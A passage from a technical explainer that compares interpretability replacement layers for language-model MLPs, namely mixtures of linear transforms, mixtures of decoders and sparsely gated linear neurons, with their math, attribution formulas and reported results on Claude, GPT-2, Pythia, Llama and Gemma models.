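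*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) gives some support for this kind of grouping. It shows that mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks, approximate the dense MLPs of pretrained language models well on the models' real activations, but not on Gaussian data. The grouping therefore depends on the inputs an MLP actually receives. The result supports sparse selection more than linear transforms, because experts usually have their own nonlinearities.

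The gates are no more expressive than transcoder features. Each gate turns on when a single linear function of the input exceeds a threshold, so the parallelogram constraint still applies, and no transform can switch on only when two digits add up to 5.

### The Jacobian and the active rank

Let g_t be the value of gate t at the input x, g_t′ the slope of φ there, M_t the matrix U_t V_t, and A the set of active transforms. The product rule gives

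J(x) = Σ_{t in A} [ g_t M_t + g_t′ (M_t x) e_tᵀ ]

The transform term, g_t M_t, describes how the output changes if the gate stays at its current value. The gate-derivative term, g_t′ (M_t x) e_tᵀ, adds the effect of the gate opening or closing a little. Both contain M_t on the left, so we can rewrite the sum as

J(x) = Σ_{t in A} M_t ( g_t I + g_t′ x e_tᵀ )

Multiplying M_t by another matrix can't raise its rank, so each transform adds at most r_t to the rank of the Jacobian. The Jacobian's rank is therefore at most the active rank, which is the sum of r_t over the active transforms.

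In Gemma 3 4B, replacing 47 active features with 47 active transforms would raise the limit from 47 to 1,504, even if all the transforms had rank 32. A MOLT can also use different matrices on different tokens, while a skip path adds the same matrix on every token. Two tokens with 47 active rank-32 transforms each could have Jacobians that differ in every dimension.

If an analyst freezes the gates, the gate-derivative term disappears and the layer becomes

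f_frozen(x′) = ( Σ_{t in A} g_t M_t ) x′

With its gates frozen at their values for the original input x, a MOLT is an exactly linear map with no constant term. At x, this map gives the MOLT's true output, so its parts sum to that output. Away from x, it can be far off. Suppose a ReLU gate has a reading of 3 and a threshold of 2, so its value is 1. Increasing the whole input by 1% raises the gate to 1.03 and M_t x by 1%, so the transform's output grows by about 4%, while the frozen layer predicts 1%. Frozen gates are therefore suitable for dividing up the output on a given prompt, but not for predicting how it changes with the input.

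As in a bilinear layer, the frozen map attributes nothing to the inputs that produced the frozen factor. In the rotation example, 9 only opens the gate, so the frozen map attributes the whole result to 6, although both numbers play the same role in addition.

### How many transforms of each rank

Lindsey and colleagues keep the ranks low because many independent full-rank matrices would have too many parameters. The mixture of decoders, from *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), uses full-rank matrices that share parameters.

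The best allocation Lindsey and colleagues tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku combined transforms of five different ranks. Mixed ranks did better than a single rank with the same total number of parameters, but the team did not explore the options fully. In the table, d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A rank-r transform has 2rd parameters in its two matrices and another d in its gate direction. The counts leave out the thresholds, which add one number each.

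| Rank | Number of transforms | Total rank | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | N | 512N | 1,025Nd |
| 256 | 2N | 512N | 1,026Nd |
| 128 | 4N | 512N | 1,028Nd |
| 64 | 8N | 512N | 1,032Nd |
| 32 | 16N | 512N | 1,040Nd |
| All | 31N | 2,560N | 5,151Nd |

The transforms of each rank together receive almost the same share of the parameters. A transcoder feature has an encoder and a decoder, or 2d parameters, so a MOLT with N = 1 has about as many parameters as 5,151 / 2 ≈ 2,576 transcoder features, but only 31 gates. With N = 4, the total rank is 10,240, equal to the number of neurons in one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs. The MLP has one gate per neuron, while the MOLT would have 124 gates in total.

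### Results on Claude models

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of equal parameter counts on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each time they doubled the parameters, they also doubled the training steps, so compute rose fourfold. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features and used 1,024 times the compute of the smallest, which corresponds to five doublings, or 32 times the parameters. The smallest transcoders so had about 310,000 features, and a MOLT with the same number of parameters would have an N of about 120 and about 3,800 transforms.

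The smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at equal L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders' results also began to level off at the largest sizes, while the MOLTs' did not. Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could explain the leveling. An active rank-512 transform and an active transcoder feature each add one to L0, so equal L0 does not mean equal complexity.

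The second comparison used Jacobian alignment and a different model, an 18-layer transformer from Anthropic's earlier circuit-tracing work. At the same L0, the MOLTs had substantially higher alignment with the original MLP than the transcoders. Alignment fell as the transcoders grew but was more stable for the MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap between the two designs to the rank limit.

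The rank limit doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse at the same L0, since their limit was no lower. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest a possible explanation. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they found that nearly all of a public transcoder's alignment came from features that closely copy one of the MLP's own neurons. When they trained transcoders of several sizes on that layer, the share of activations from these neuron copies fell from 25% to 13% as the number of features grew from 32,000 to 1 million. A similar drop may have occurred in the 18-layer model.

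High alignment is weaker evidence for a MOLT than it would be for a transcoder. In Olah's toy model, a rank-3 MOLT transform achieves perfect alignment at the repeated point even though its mechanism is false.

All these results come from Anthropic's own models. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reproduced this kind of replacement layer on open models, and that its advantages and disadvantages compared with transcoders were an open question. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still described the method as preliminary.

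### When a transform acts and what it does

Interpreting a transform involves separately describing which tokens open its gate and what its matrix does to the input.

The gates seem about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues looked at text that activated each transform and found that some transforms in early layers respond to particular tokens, while some in middle and later layers respond to more abstract aspects of the context. High-rank transforms tended to be active more often, but their gates still looked interpretable. For example, one was active on periods and another on Spanish text. Lindsey and colleagues assessed this qualitatively, without a score like the detection score that Paulo and colleagues used for skip transcoders.

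The matrices are much harder to interpret. A label such as "Spanish text" describes when a high-rank transform is active, but its matrix may do hundreds of different things to the input. If a few such transforms supply much of the layer's output, the MOLT has moved part of the MLP's behavior from the error node into large, unexplained matrices. A transform at least limits this problem to a describable set of tokens, whereas a skip path has it on every token.

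Lindsey and colleagues first tried to read the matrices from their weights. They trained one SAE on the residual stream just before the MOLT and another just after it. For each transform, they looked for the pairs of features with the strongest connection, which for an earlier feature s and a later feature q is

e_q · (U_t V_t d_s)

The resulting pairs were hard to interpret. The researchers suspect interference between overlapping feature directions, which also affects the raw connections between transcoder features. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in a small language model whose real connections were about as large as those caused by interference, so keeping only the largest connections would not separate the two.

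Low rank can make the overlap worse because V_t projects every feature direction into r_t dimensions. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, but after a random projection to 32 dimensions it is about ±0.18. Features that barely interfere in the residual stream can therefore interfere strongly inside a transform.

Barez and colleagues list "complexity of matrix analysis" as the main limitation of MOLTs. They also say the method has the benefit of directly revealing the implemented operations. The second claim overstates the results so far, because the operations were the part that Lindsey and colleagues had trouble interpreting.

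### Edges labelled with transforms

They had more success with attribution graphs, where only the features and transforms active on one prompt matter. The nodes are SAE features, because a transform doesn't write to a fixed direction and so can't serve as a node the way a transcoder feature can. Each edge is labeled with the transforms that contributed to it.

Lindsey and colleagues compare transforms to attention heads. A head multiplies a vector from another position by a fixed low-rank matrix and by an attention weight that depends on the input. A transform does the same at a single position, with its gate in place of the attention weight. Holding the attention weight or the gate fixed makes either operation a linear map.

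The frozen-gate formula shows how an edge can divide among transforms. Let s be an SAE feature before the layer, with activation z_s and decoder d_s, and let q be an SAE feature after it, with encoder e_q. With normalization frozen as well, the influence of s on q is

edge(s → q) = z_s [ e_q · d_s + Σ_t g_t ( e_q · M_t d_s ) ]

The term e_q · d_s is the direct path along the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP, and each remaining term is the path through one transform. Suppose s has an activation of 3 and the direct dot product is 0.4, so the direct path contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One transform has a gate of 2 and a connection of 0.25, so it adds 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Another has a gate of 0.5 and a connection of −0.2, so it subtracts 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The edge totals 2.4, and most of the MLP's part comes through the first transform.

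The connection e_q · M_t d_s depends only on the weights, as in a transcoder. Only the activation and the gate change from prompt to prompt. With 47 source features and ten active transforms of average rank 83, computing every vector M_t d_s in Gemma 3 4B would take about 200 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern processor. Reading the resulting graph is harder, because 47 source and 47 target features have 2,209 possible edges, and each edge can have ten labelled parts. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs somewhat more unwieldy than those from transcoders.

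In some graphs, transforms performed interpretable computations, but in others their labels explained little. Many edges ran through transforms that respond to key words such as "is" or "Assistant", and it was unclear what those transforms contributed. Some labels also repeated what the source feature showed, as when a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. A transform for countries in general would have suggested a rule that maps each country to its capital. A transform specific to France is closer to an entry in a lookup table, which MOLTs were meant to avoid.

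Freezing the gates also means that the labels in such a graph identify each transform but not what activated it. A gate depends on its input along a single direction, so an analyst can trace it back to earlier features, as with a transcoder feature. This would show, for example, whether the word "is" alone opened a gate or other parts of the context helped. It would also add a second kind of edge to the graph, from features to gates.

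### Rewriting the autoencoder's error

Using SAE features as nodes brings back the SAEs' errors, which are separate from the MOLT's own error. Even if a MOLT reproduced an MLP perfectly, the graph would still have error nodes wherever an SAE failed to reconstruct the residual stream.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the transforms could make some of this missing information readable, though they had not tried it. Some concepts may be too rare to get their own feature in an SAE of limited size, but the model could build them from a common feature and a common transform. Suppose an SAE has a feature for Bhutan but none for its capital, Thimphu. If the MOLT had a transform that maps countries to their capitals, an analyst could describe the vector for Thimphu as "Bhutan, passed through the capital transform".

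The algebra uses the same frozen gates. Before the layer, the residual stream is a sum of SAE features and an error ε. After it, the stream is

x_next = Σ_s z_s d_s + Σ_{s,t} z_s g_t M_t d_s + ( I + Σ_t g_t M_t ) ε + δ

where δ is the MOLT's own error, and the constant terms are left out. Every term in the double sum belongs to a pair of one feature and one transform. The next SAE reconstructs part of x_next and leaves the rest as its error. If the analyst also fixes which of its features are active, the SAE becomes affine, and its error divides among the terms of this formula. With 47 active features and ten active transforms, there are 470 pairs.

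The pairs don't account for all of the next SAE's error, which can also contain parts of the original features, part of δ, and whatever remains of ε after it passes through the layer. In a graph with many layers, the error inherited from earlier layers could still be large. A pair is also only a candidate for a concept. The formula assigns a vector to every combination of an active feature and an active transform, and interference could produce many meaningless ones.

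In a graph, a successful decomposition would replace a path through an error node with an edge that passes through transforms in consecutive layers. The Bhutan feature could influence a later feature through the capital transform in one layer and another transform in the next, without a node for Thimphu in between. If each layer has ten active transforms, there are 100 possible chains of transforms across two layers and 1,000 across three, so an analyst would need to find the few that carry most of the influence.

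## Mixture of decoders: sparse gates over full-rank decoder matrices

A mixture of decoders (MxD) can have tens of thousands of full-rank matrices because they share nearly all their parameters. A MOLT's matrices are separate, so it can have hundreds of them only if most have low rank. Oldfield and colleagues introduced MxDs in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* in May 2025. They argue that transcoders are inaccurate because they switch single output vectors on and off, and that a replacement layer should switch whole linear maps instead.

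### Many decoders from one matrix

Like the MLP it replaces, an MxD first computes a hidden vector z. Its encoder is newly trained, but it uses the same kind of nonlinearity, and z has as many units as the MLP has neurons. For GPT-2 and the Pythia models, z = φ(Eᵀx), where φ is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. For Llama, z is the usual GLU product, ψ(E_gateᵀx) ⊙ Eᵀx. Nothing makes z sparse, so all its units can contribute on every token.

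The MLP would now multiply z by a single decoder matrix. An MxD has N decoder matrices, called experts, and a sparse gate for each:

a = TopK(Gᵀx)

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z

In the version for Llama 3.2 3B, N is 86,015. If the experts were independent, this one layer would need 2.16 trillion parameters, roughly 700 times as many as the whole model. Oldfield and colleagues instead derive every expert from one shared matrix D:

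W_n = D diag(c_n)

Row h of D is the direction that hidden unit h writes to. The vector c_n has one number per output dimension, and diag(c_n) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying D on the right by diag(c_n) scales each column of D by the corresponding entry of c_n.

Each expert needs only its vector c_n and a gate direction, which together have as many parameters as a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors. An MxD can therefore have almost as many experts as a transcoder of the same size has features.

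Each expert also has the same rank as D if its c_n contains no zeros, because diag(c_n) is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. Oldfield and colleagues measured 2,000 experts in each of four trained MxDs and found that the average rank was 99% of the maximum.

Since W_nᵀz equals c_n ⊙ Dᵀz, the layer never has to build the experts:

MxD(x) = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

Here C is the matrix whose rows are the vectors c_n. Suppose there are three hidden units, with z = (2, 1, 0.5), and two output dimensions. If the rows of D are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 2), then

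Dᵀz = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) + 0.5(0, 2) = (3, 2)

Suppose two experts are active. The first has c = (1, 1) and a gate of 1, and the second has c = (−1, 0.5) and a gate of 2. Computed separately, they contribute (3, 2) and 2 × (−3, 1) = (−6, 2), which add up to (−3, 4). The short form first combines the experts into one vector of multipliers, (1, 1) + 2(−1, 0.5) = (−1, 2), then multiplies (3, 2) by it elementwise, which also gives (−3, 4).

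The short form also shows that the experts differ only in how they rescale the coordinates of the same vector Dᵀz. In Llama, an expert's matrix has about 25 million entries, but only the 3,072 numbers in its vector c_n distinguish it from the other experts. Those numbers scale individual coordinates of the residual stream, whereas the directions that represent concepts usually mix many coordinates, so c_n is unlikely to be interpretable on its own.

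### Accuracy on four language models

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers, about a third of them MxDs and the rest transcoders and skip transcoders. They chose the number of experts so that each MxD had as many parameters as the transcoder it was compared with, while the skip transcoders had slightly more.

| Model | Parameters in the layer | Transcoder features | MxD hidden units | MxD experts |
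|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37.7M | 24,576 | 3,072 | 21,490 |
| Pythia 410M | 67.1M | 32,768 | 4,096 | 28,658 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 268M | 65,536 | 8,192 | 57,330 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 604M | 98,304 | 8,192 | 86,015 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction (how closely a layer's output matches the MLP's) from replacement (how well the whole model works with the substitute in place). The MxDs did better on both. Their reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than the transcoders', with the largest gaps when few units were active. The model's next-token loss was lower with an MxD than with either baseline at every level of sparsity.

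The researchers also gave each model the first four words of 512 web texts and compared its continuations before and after the swap. This test is stricter because one changed word usually changes everything after it. The MxDs matched the original continuations far more often than the baselines did. In the eight printed examples for Pythia 410M, the text is identical to the original in seven with the MxD, three with the transcoder and one with the skip transcoder. For GPT-2, the counts are four, zero and one.

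These tests replaced one MLP at a time, so they don't show how errors would build up if MxDs replaced every MLP. The training runs were also short, at 480 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and colleagues used for skip transcoders. Short training may have favored the MxDs, because their shared matrix D learns from every token, while a feature in the GPT-2 transcoder with 32 active units learns from only about 0.13% of them, or some 625,000 tokens.

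The MxD's advantage was smaller in a partial run on one layer of Gemma 2 27B. After 50,000 steps, the normalized error was 0.119 for the transcoder, 0.093 for the skip transcoder and 0.069 for the MxD. The MxD's error was 42% lower than the transcoder's, far less than a tenfold reduction, though all three replacement layers were still improving.

### How much the dense part contributes

A low error means less for an MxD than for a transcoder, because an MxD can contain the original MLP. Suppose E and D are copies of the MLP's encoder and decoder, one expert has a vector of ones and a bias that holds its gate at 1, and all the other vectors c_n are zero. The layer then equals the MLP exactly and has only one working expert, but it doesn't help explain the MLP. Jacobian alignment would not reveal the problem, since an exact copy scores 1.

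The trained MxDs are not this extreme, but several results suggest that the dense part supplies much of the output. The next-token loss hardly changed with the number of active experts, whereas one would expect more experts to lower it if they supplied most of the output. The encoder's form mattered a great deal. With Llama's own type of GLU, the error was almost ten times lower than with an ungated encoder. On the other three models, using GELU instead of ReLU cut the error by up to half.

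A comparison with low-rank experts supports the same conclusion. Oldfield and colleagues kept the dense encoder and sparse gates but limited the rank of the decoders, adjusting the number of experts to keep the parameter count equal. Accuracy fell as the rank fell, so full rank helps, but even the low-rank versions were far more accurate than transcoders. Most of the advantage over transcoders must therefore come from something the full-rank and low-rank mixtures share, and the dense hidden layer is the obvious candidate.

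The dense layer also limits what we can learn from MxDs about how MLPs work. An MxD runs a full-width hidden layer on every token, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the hypothesis Boix-Adsera tested, that an MLP's computation is approximately sparse.

The trained MxDs also developed a shared expert that was active on every token, leaving K − 1 places for more specialized ones. Because it is always active, it can't be described by what triggers it. Oldfield and colleagues compare it to a skip path. To check whether it had merely relearned the MLP's decoder, they measured the distance between its matrix and the decoder in GPT-2, which was 208. This was almost as large as the distance of 222 between D and the original decoder, and they concluded that the shared expert was different.

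However, the encoder started from random weights, so its hidden units need not be in the same order as the MLP's neurons. A different order would make the distance large even if the two layers computed the same function. Running the layer with only the shared expert and measuring the error would be more informative.

Varying the number of active experts during training, for instance between 16 and 48 instead of always 32, largely removed the shared expert and barely affected the error. The hidden layer is still dense, though, and the experts could still share a large component if their vectors c_n were similar.

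### Probing and steering the experts

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the gates of MxDs with 32 active experts respond to recognizable concepts. In 24 tasks, the concept was a property of a whole text, such as its language, its topic or the profession of the person it described. For each task, they selected the 100 experts whose gate readings differed most between the two classes, trained a classifier on each one and reported the best score. The MxDs were competitive with transcoders, and on news topics they did better than SAEs. On ten harder tasks, which required recognizing facts about a person from the tokens of their surname, the MxDs did slightly worse on average than the baselines.

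The probes use only the gates, so their scores don't measure what an expert does to z. A gate is a linear map followed by TopK, the same as a transcoder feature's encoder, so similar scores are unsurprising.

In the steering experiment, the researchers amplified one expert at a time by adding 100 times its output, W_nᵀz, to the layer's output. For each expert, they had the model continue the words "Let's talk about" ten times. Two language models rated how much the ten continuations had in common and how fluent they were. Over the first 100 experts, the trade-off between the two ratings was similar to that for transcoder features.

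But the judges rated whether the continuations shared any theme, without seeing a description of the expert, so the theme they found may not be the one that activates the expert. The added vector also depends on z, so it changes from token to token, while steering with a transcoder feature adds the same vector every time. An expert that pushed the text toward politics in one context might do something else in another, and testing on a single prompt can't rule this out.

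### What an analyst has to freeze

The experts are linear in z, but z is a nonlinear function of the input x. Freezing the expert gates turns Cᵀa into a constant vector m and leaves

m ⊙ Dᵀz(x)

which is still an MLP as wide as the original, whereas a MOLT with frozen gates is already linear.

To make the MxD linear in x, the analyst must also freeze a number inside every hidden unit. In the GLU version, let s be the observed value of ψ(E_gateᵀx). With both m and s fixed, and leaving out biases, the layer becomes

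f_frozen(x′) = m ⊙ Dᵀ( s ⊙ Eᵀx′ )

This gives the MxD's true output at the original input. For Llama with 32 active experts, it requires freezing 8,192 numbers in s as well as the 32 expert gates.

A GELU unit has no separate gate, so there are two ways to linearize it. GELU multiplies its input p by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on p, and the analyst can freeze that number. At p = 1 it is 0.84, so the unit becomes 0.84p, and the contributions to p account for the whole activation. The analyst can instead use the tangent line, which at p = 1 is 1.08p − 0.24. This correctly predicts the effect of a small change, but the constant −0.24 can't be attributed to any source. The strength of a feature's path through this unit would differ by almost 30% between the two methods.

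Now let v_s be the vector that an earlier feature s added to the residual stream, and let e_q be the encoder of an SAE feature q after the layer. To avoid confusion with the feature's name, write the frozen hidden gates as γ. With attention and normalization frozen, the edge along the direct path and through the MxD is

edge(s → q) = e_q · v_s + Σ_n a_n e_q · [ c_n ⊙ Dᵀ( γ ⊙ Eᵀv_s ) ]

The sum divides the edge among experts, so an analyst could label the edge as in a MOLT graph. The sum also takes little compute. For Llama, computing the part inside the brackets that all experts share takes about 50 million multiplications per source.

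The weights behind the edge are less useful than a MOLT's, because the connection between two features through a given expert depends on γ, which changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the up reading of one hidden unit, and the path from that unit through an expert with a gate of 1 has a weight of 0.4. If the hidden unit's gate is 1.5, the path contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the hidden unit's gate is 0.1 on another prompt, the path contributes only 0.08, even though the feature, the expert and the expert's gate are unchanged. Dunefsky and colleagues originally replaced the MLP to avoid this problem.

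Treating the hidden units as nodes would restore weights that don't change with the input. The connection from unit h through expert n to feature q is e_q · (c_n ⊙ d_h), where d_h is row h of D. But each target feature would have up to 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 incoming paths, from units that nobody has trained to be sparse or easy to label.

Freezing the gates also hides more of the computation than it does in a MOLT. Each term in the GLU version is the product of the expert gate, the hidden unit's gate and its up reading, all functions of x, and the frozen edges show only the sources of the up reading. An analyst can easily trace the 32 expert gates back to earlier features because each depends on a single direction, but tracing the hidden gates too would add thousands of targets.

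An attribution graph built this way would have small error nodes, but much of the influence would instead run through the unlabelled hidden layer. An analyst could freeze the original MLP's neurons in the same way and have no error nodes. Unlike the original MLP, the MxD divides each edge among experts, so its value for circuit tracing depends on whether those experts have understandable effects.

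### Shared full-rank or separate low-rank matrices

Lindsey and colleagues learned of MxDs while publishing their work on MOLTs and added a comparison that focuses on how the two designs save parameters. For attribution, what the matrices act on matters at least as much.

The table compares the MxD for Llama 3.2 3B with a hypothetical MOLT of the same size, which uses the mix of ranks that worked best on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

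| | MxD | MOLT |
|---|---|---|
| Each matrix acts on | Dense hidden vector z | Layer input x |
| Highest rank of one matrix | 3,072 | 32 to 512 |
| Parameters specific to one matrix | 3,072 | 197,000 to 3.1 million |
| Number of gated matrices | 86,015 | About 1,200 |
| Frozen to make the layer linear | Expert gates and 8,192 hidden gates | Transform gates |

The MxD has about 70 times as many gates, so its experts can respond to much more specific contexts, but a MOLT transform is far less constrained in what it does. In the earlier addition example, one transform could rotate a circle of digits by 36° and another by 72°. Two MxD experts can't apply those two rotations to the same set of hidden vectors, because their outputs differ only by a rescaling of each coordinate, which can't turn a circle by 36°. An MxD could still produce the right sums, but the rotation would have to happen in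 the dense hidden layer, where it couldn't be seen from the experts' labels.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank encourages transforms with narrower and more interpretable roles, though they say they are not yet confident about the advantages of either design. They had difficulty reading transforms from the weights, which is some reason to doubt this. The case for low rank is stronger for the rank-32 transforms than for the largest ones.

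MxDs have the better published evidence on accuracy, with next-token loss measured on four open models and code available to check. They are a natural choice for putting a layer with labelled gates into a working model. In one benchmark, an MxD took 1.46 milliseconds to process a batch, compared with 1.39 for a transcoder-style layer of the same size. Running either in place of the MLP would still take a lot of compute, since the Llama versions have eight times as many parameters as the MLP. Boix-Adsera suggests using low-rank routers to make mixtures of experts more efficient, and these might reduce the compute needed for the gates.

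MOLTs have the clearer advantage for circuit tracing because the connections through their transforms are fixed. Neither group trained the other's design, so we don't know how much accuracy a MOLT gives up for this advantage. A fair test would train both on the same MLP, along with an MxD that has only its shared expert, to separate the contribution of the sparse gates from that of the dense layer.

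## Very small linear experts and piecewise-linear layers

MOLTs and MxDs choose among whole matrices. A layer can instead use a great many rank-one matrices, the smallest possible. Ordinary ReLU layers already do this, because each active neuron adds one rank-one matrix to the layer's Jacobian.

### Regions and the gates that select them

A ReLU neuron divides its input space in two with a flat boundary. On one side the neuron outputs zero, and on the other, where it is active, its output is an affine function of the input. Suppose a layer has two neurons, ReLU(x₁), which writes to u₁, and ReLU(x₂ − 1), which writes to u₂. Their boundaries cut the plane into four regions with a different affine function in each. The layer computes x₁u₁ + (x₂ − 1)u₂ where both neurons are active, and x₁u₁ where only the first is.

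*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on/off pattern form a single convex region (a polytope). A layer with n neurons therefore has at most 2ⁿ regions. For a ReLU layer the size of GPT-2 small's MLPs, with 3,072 neurons, that limit is about 10⁹²⁵. Not every pattern is possible with only 768 input dimensions, which lowers the maximum to about 10⁷⁴⁹. A trillion tokens of text would fall in at most a trillion of these regions, so nearly all of them would have no examples to explain.

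The maximum number of linear regions is far above what a typical network produces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that, on average, the number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But a model's inputs do not lie along one line, and Serra and Ramalingam, in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), describe enumerating a trained network's regions as prohibitive.

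Describing a layer by its neurons is much shorter than describing it region by region. Two neighboring regions usually differ in the state of one neuron, so their linear maps differ by one rank-one matrix, d_i e_iᵀ. An analyst who understands the 3,072 gates and the rank-one maps they switch on can work out the map in any region. A transcoder provides the same kind of description, and this approach depends on each gate being meaningful on its own.

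Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call a region's on/off pattern its spline code. They grouped codes from GPT-2 small by how many neurons differed, and many groups had a clear theme. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The patterns alone therefore contain a lot of information about meaning. However, they were unsure whether the approach was worthwhile, because it replaces feature directions that hold everywhere with directions that hold only locally.

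In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) compared on/off states with full activations in the last layer of GPT-2 small. The two predicted whether a token needed nonlinear processing about equally well, with 79.2% accuracy for the on/off states and 78.8% for the full activations. But the on/off states explained only 22% of the variance in the size of the nonlinear correction, compared with 36% for the full activations, so a useful description includes how strongly each gate is open. Balogh also fitted polynomials to the part of the output that a linear map misses. On the tokens where that part was largest, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in one late layer and 26% in the last, which is further evidence against replacing an MLP with a single polynomial that has no gates.

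### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built a layer almost entirely out of gates and rank-one maps. It is a mixture of experts in which each expert is a single neuron with no nonlinearity of its own. Schug calls the design sgatlin, for sparsely gated linear neurons:

g = product-top-k( W_key W_query x )

sgatlin(x) = Σ_{i: g_i ≠ 0} g_i (v_i · x) u_i

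Neuron i reads from direction v_i and writes to direction u_i. The vector g has one entry per neuron, and all but k are zero. The full layer sums 16 parallel copies, called channels. Each channel has its own neurons and k = 8, so 128 neurons are active on every token. Under Schug's scaling rule, a model with about 4 billion parameters has 14 layers, 896 residual-stream dimensions and 160,000 neurons per layer.

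Scoring 160,000 neurons separately would take about 143 million multiplications per token. Product top-k avoids this by giving each channel two short lists of scores. With 100 scores in each list, there are 10,000 pairs, one for each neuron in the channel. A neuron's score is the sum of its pair. If the first list is (5, 2, 0) and the second is (3, 1, −1), the two highest sums are 5 + 3 = 8 and 5 + 1 = 6. The k highest sums can only come from the k highest scores in each list, so with k = 8 the layer compares only 64 sums. Computing all the lists takes about half a million multiplications.

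The saving restricts which neurons can be active together. Write s(i, j) for the score of the neuron that uses entry i of the first list and entry j of the second. Then

s(1, 1) + s(2, 2) = s(1, 2) + s(2, 1)

If neurons (1, 1) and (2, 2) both reach the cutoff, at least one of (1, 2) and (2, 1) must reach it too. This is the same parallelogram constraint as on transcoder features, but applied to sets of neurons. Schug found the expected sign of this in a trained model, where neurons that shared a list entry tended to be active together.

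### Products, but no extra rank

The gates pass through no function other than the selection, so an active gate is a linear reading of the input, g_i = k_i · x. Each active neuron then contributes

(k_i · x)(v_i · x) u_i

This is a rank-one MOLT transform with top-k selection in place of a threshold. It also closely resembles a feature in the proposed bilinear transcoder, but selection depends on one of the two readings instead of their product. The layer can therefore compute products exactly. While the same neurons stay selected, its output is a quadratic function of the input. Schug's description of the layer as linear is correct only when the gates are frozen.

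As in a bilinear transcoder, each active neuron adds only a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian. The Jacobian's rank is therefore at most 128, or 14% of the 896 dimensions in the 4-billion-parameter model.

A theorem by Boix-Adsera shows why such a layer can be accurate despite its low rank. If each input is a combination of a few nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors, a few gated linear neurons can closely approximate any linear map. For example, if every input is one of 896 perpendicular unit vectors and the target is the identity map, a layer with 896 neurons can reproduce the target exactly with only one neuron active at a time and its gate held constant. However, its Jacobian has rank 1 instead of 896, and a Jacobian alignment of 1/√896, or about 0.03. The layer has zero error despite this almost completely wrong Jacobian because the data contains no inputs slightly displaced from these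 vectors in the other directions. Gaussian inputs vary in every direction, and for them Boix-Adsera proved that sparse experts with constant gates can't approximate even the identity map well if they have fewer active neurons than half the number of dimensions, unless the number of possible expert combinations is exponentially large.

Frozen gates make influence cheap to compute. If neuron s has an activation a_s = g_s (v_s · x), its direct contribution to the activation of a later neuron t is

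edge(s → t) = a_s × g_t × (v_t · u_s)

As in a transcoder, the dot product depends only on the weights. The frozen edge omits k_t · u_s, which links s to t's gate and also depends only on the weights. Schug notes that the whole model up to its final softmax is one affine map when gates, attention patterns and normalization are all frozen, but does not build attribution graphs.

### Training the layer with the model

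Schug trained language models with Sgatlin in place of their MLPs from the start, so Sgatlin does not imitate an existing MLP as a replacement layer does. Such a model has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes. But studying it does not explain any model that already exists, and making it readable may make it a worse language model.

To measure the effect on performance, Schug trained models of different sizes at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, on a public text dataset. Schug compared sgatlin with GELU and SwiGLU MLPs, a conventional mixture with 2 of 16 experts active, and PEER, an earlier layer that also uses single-neuron experts. Schug reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets, but elsewhere describes its performance more cautiously as competitive. Schug chose the learning rate and related settings using a SwiGLU model,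 so the tuning did not favor sgatlin.

The linear experts were important to this result. At the largest budget, a sgatlin model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.2. Adding Swish, GELU or ReLU to the neurons raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1, while switching to PEER's gating network raised it only to 18.3. One likely reason for the larger increase, at least for ReLU, is that it outputs zero whenever a selected neuron's pre-activation is negative, so some of the 128 selected neurons contribute nothing.

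These are small training runs, despite the models' large parameter counts. The 4-billion-parameter version applies only about 3.2 million of its neuron weights to each token. Sparse models like this can also take longer to train than dense models that use the same number of operations, because current chips are much better at dense computation.

The closest test of whether such experts can imitate an MLP is by Boix-Adsera, who trained mixtures of single-neuron experts to copy MLPs in three small models. The best versions added a small dense expert that was always on. In some cases they matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active neurons. For Pythia 70M, a version with 256 active neurons and no dense expert had an FVU of 0.030, and replacing half of those neurons with a dense expert lowered it to 0.023. The accuracy is good, but 256 active neurons is several times the L0 of most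 transcoders used in circuit tracing.

### Patching the gates in factual recall

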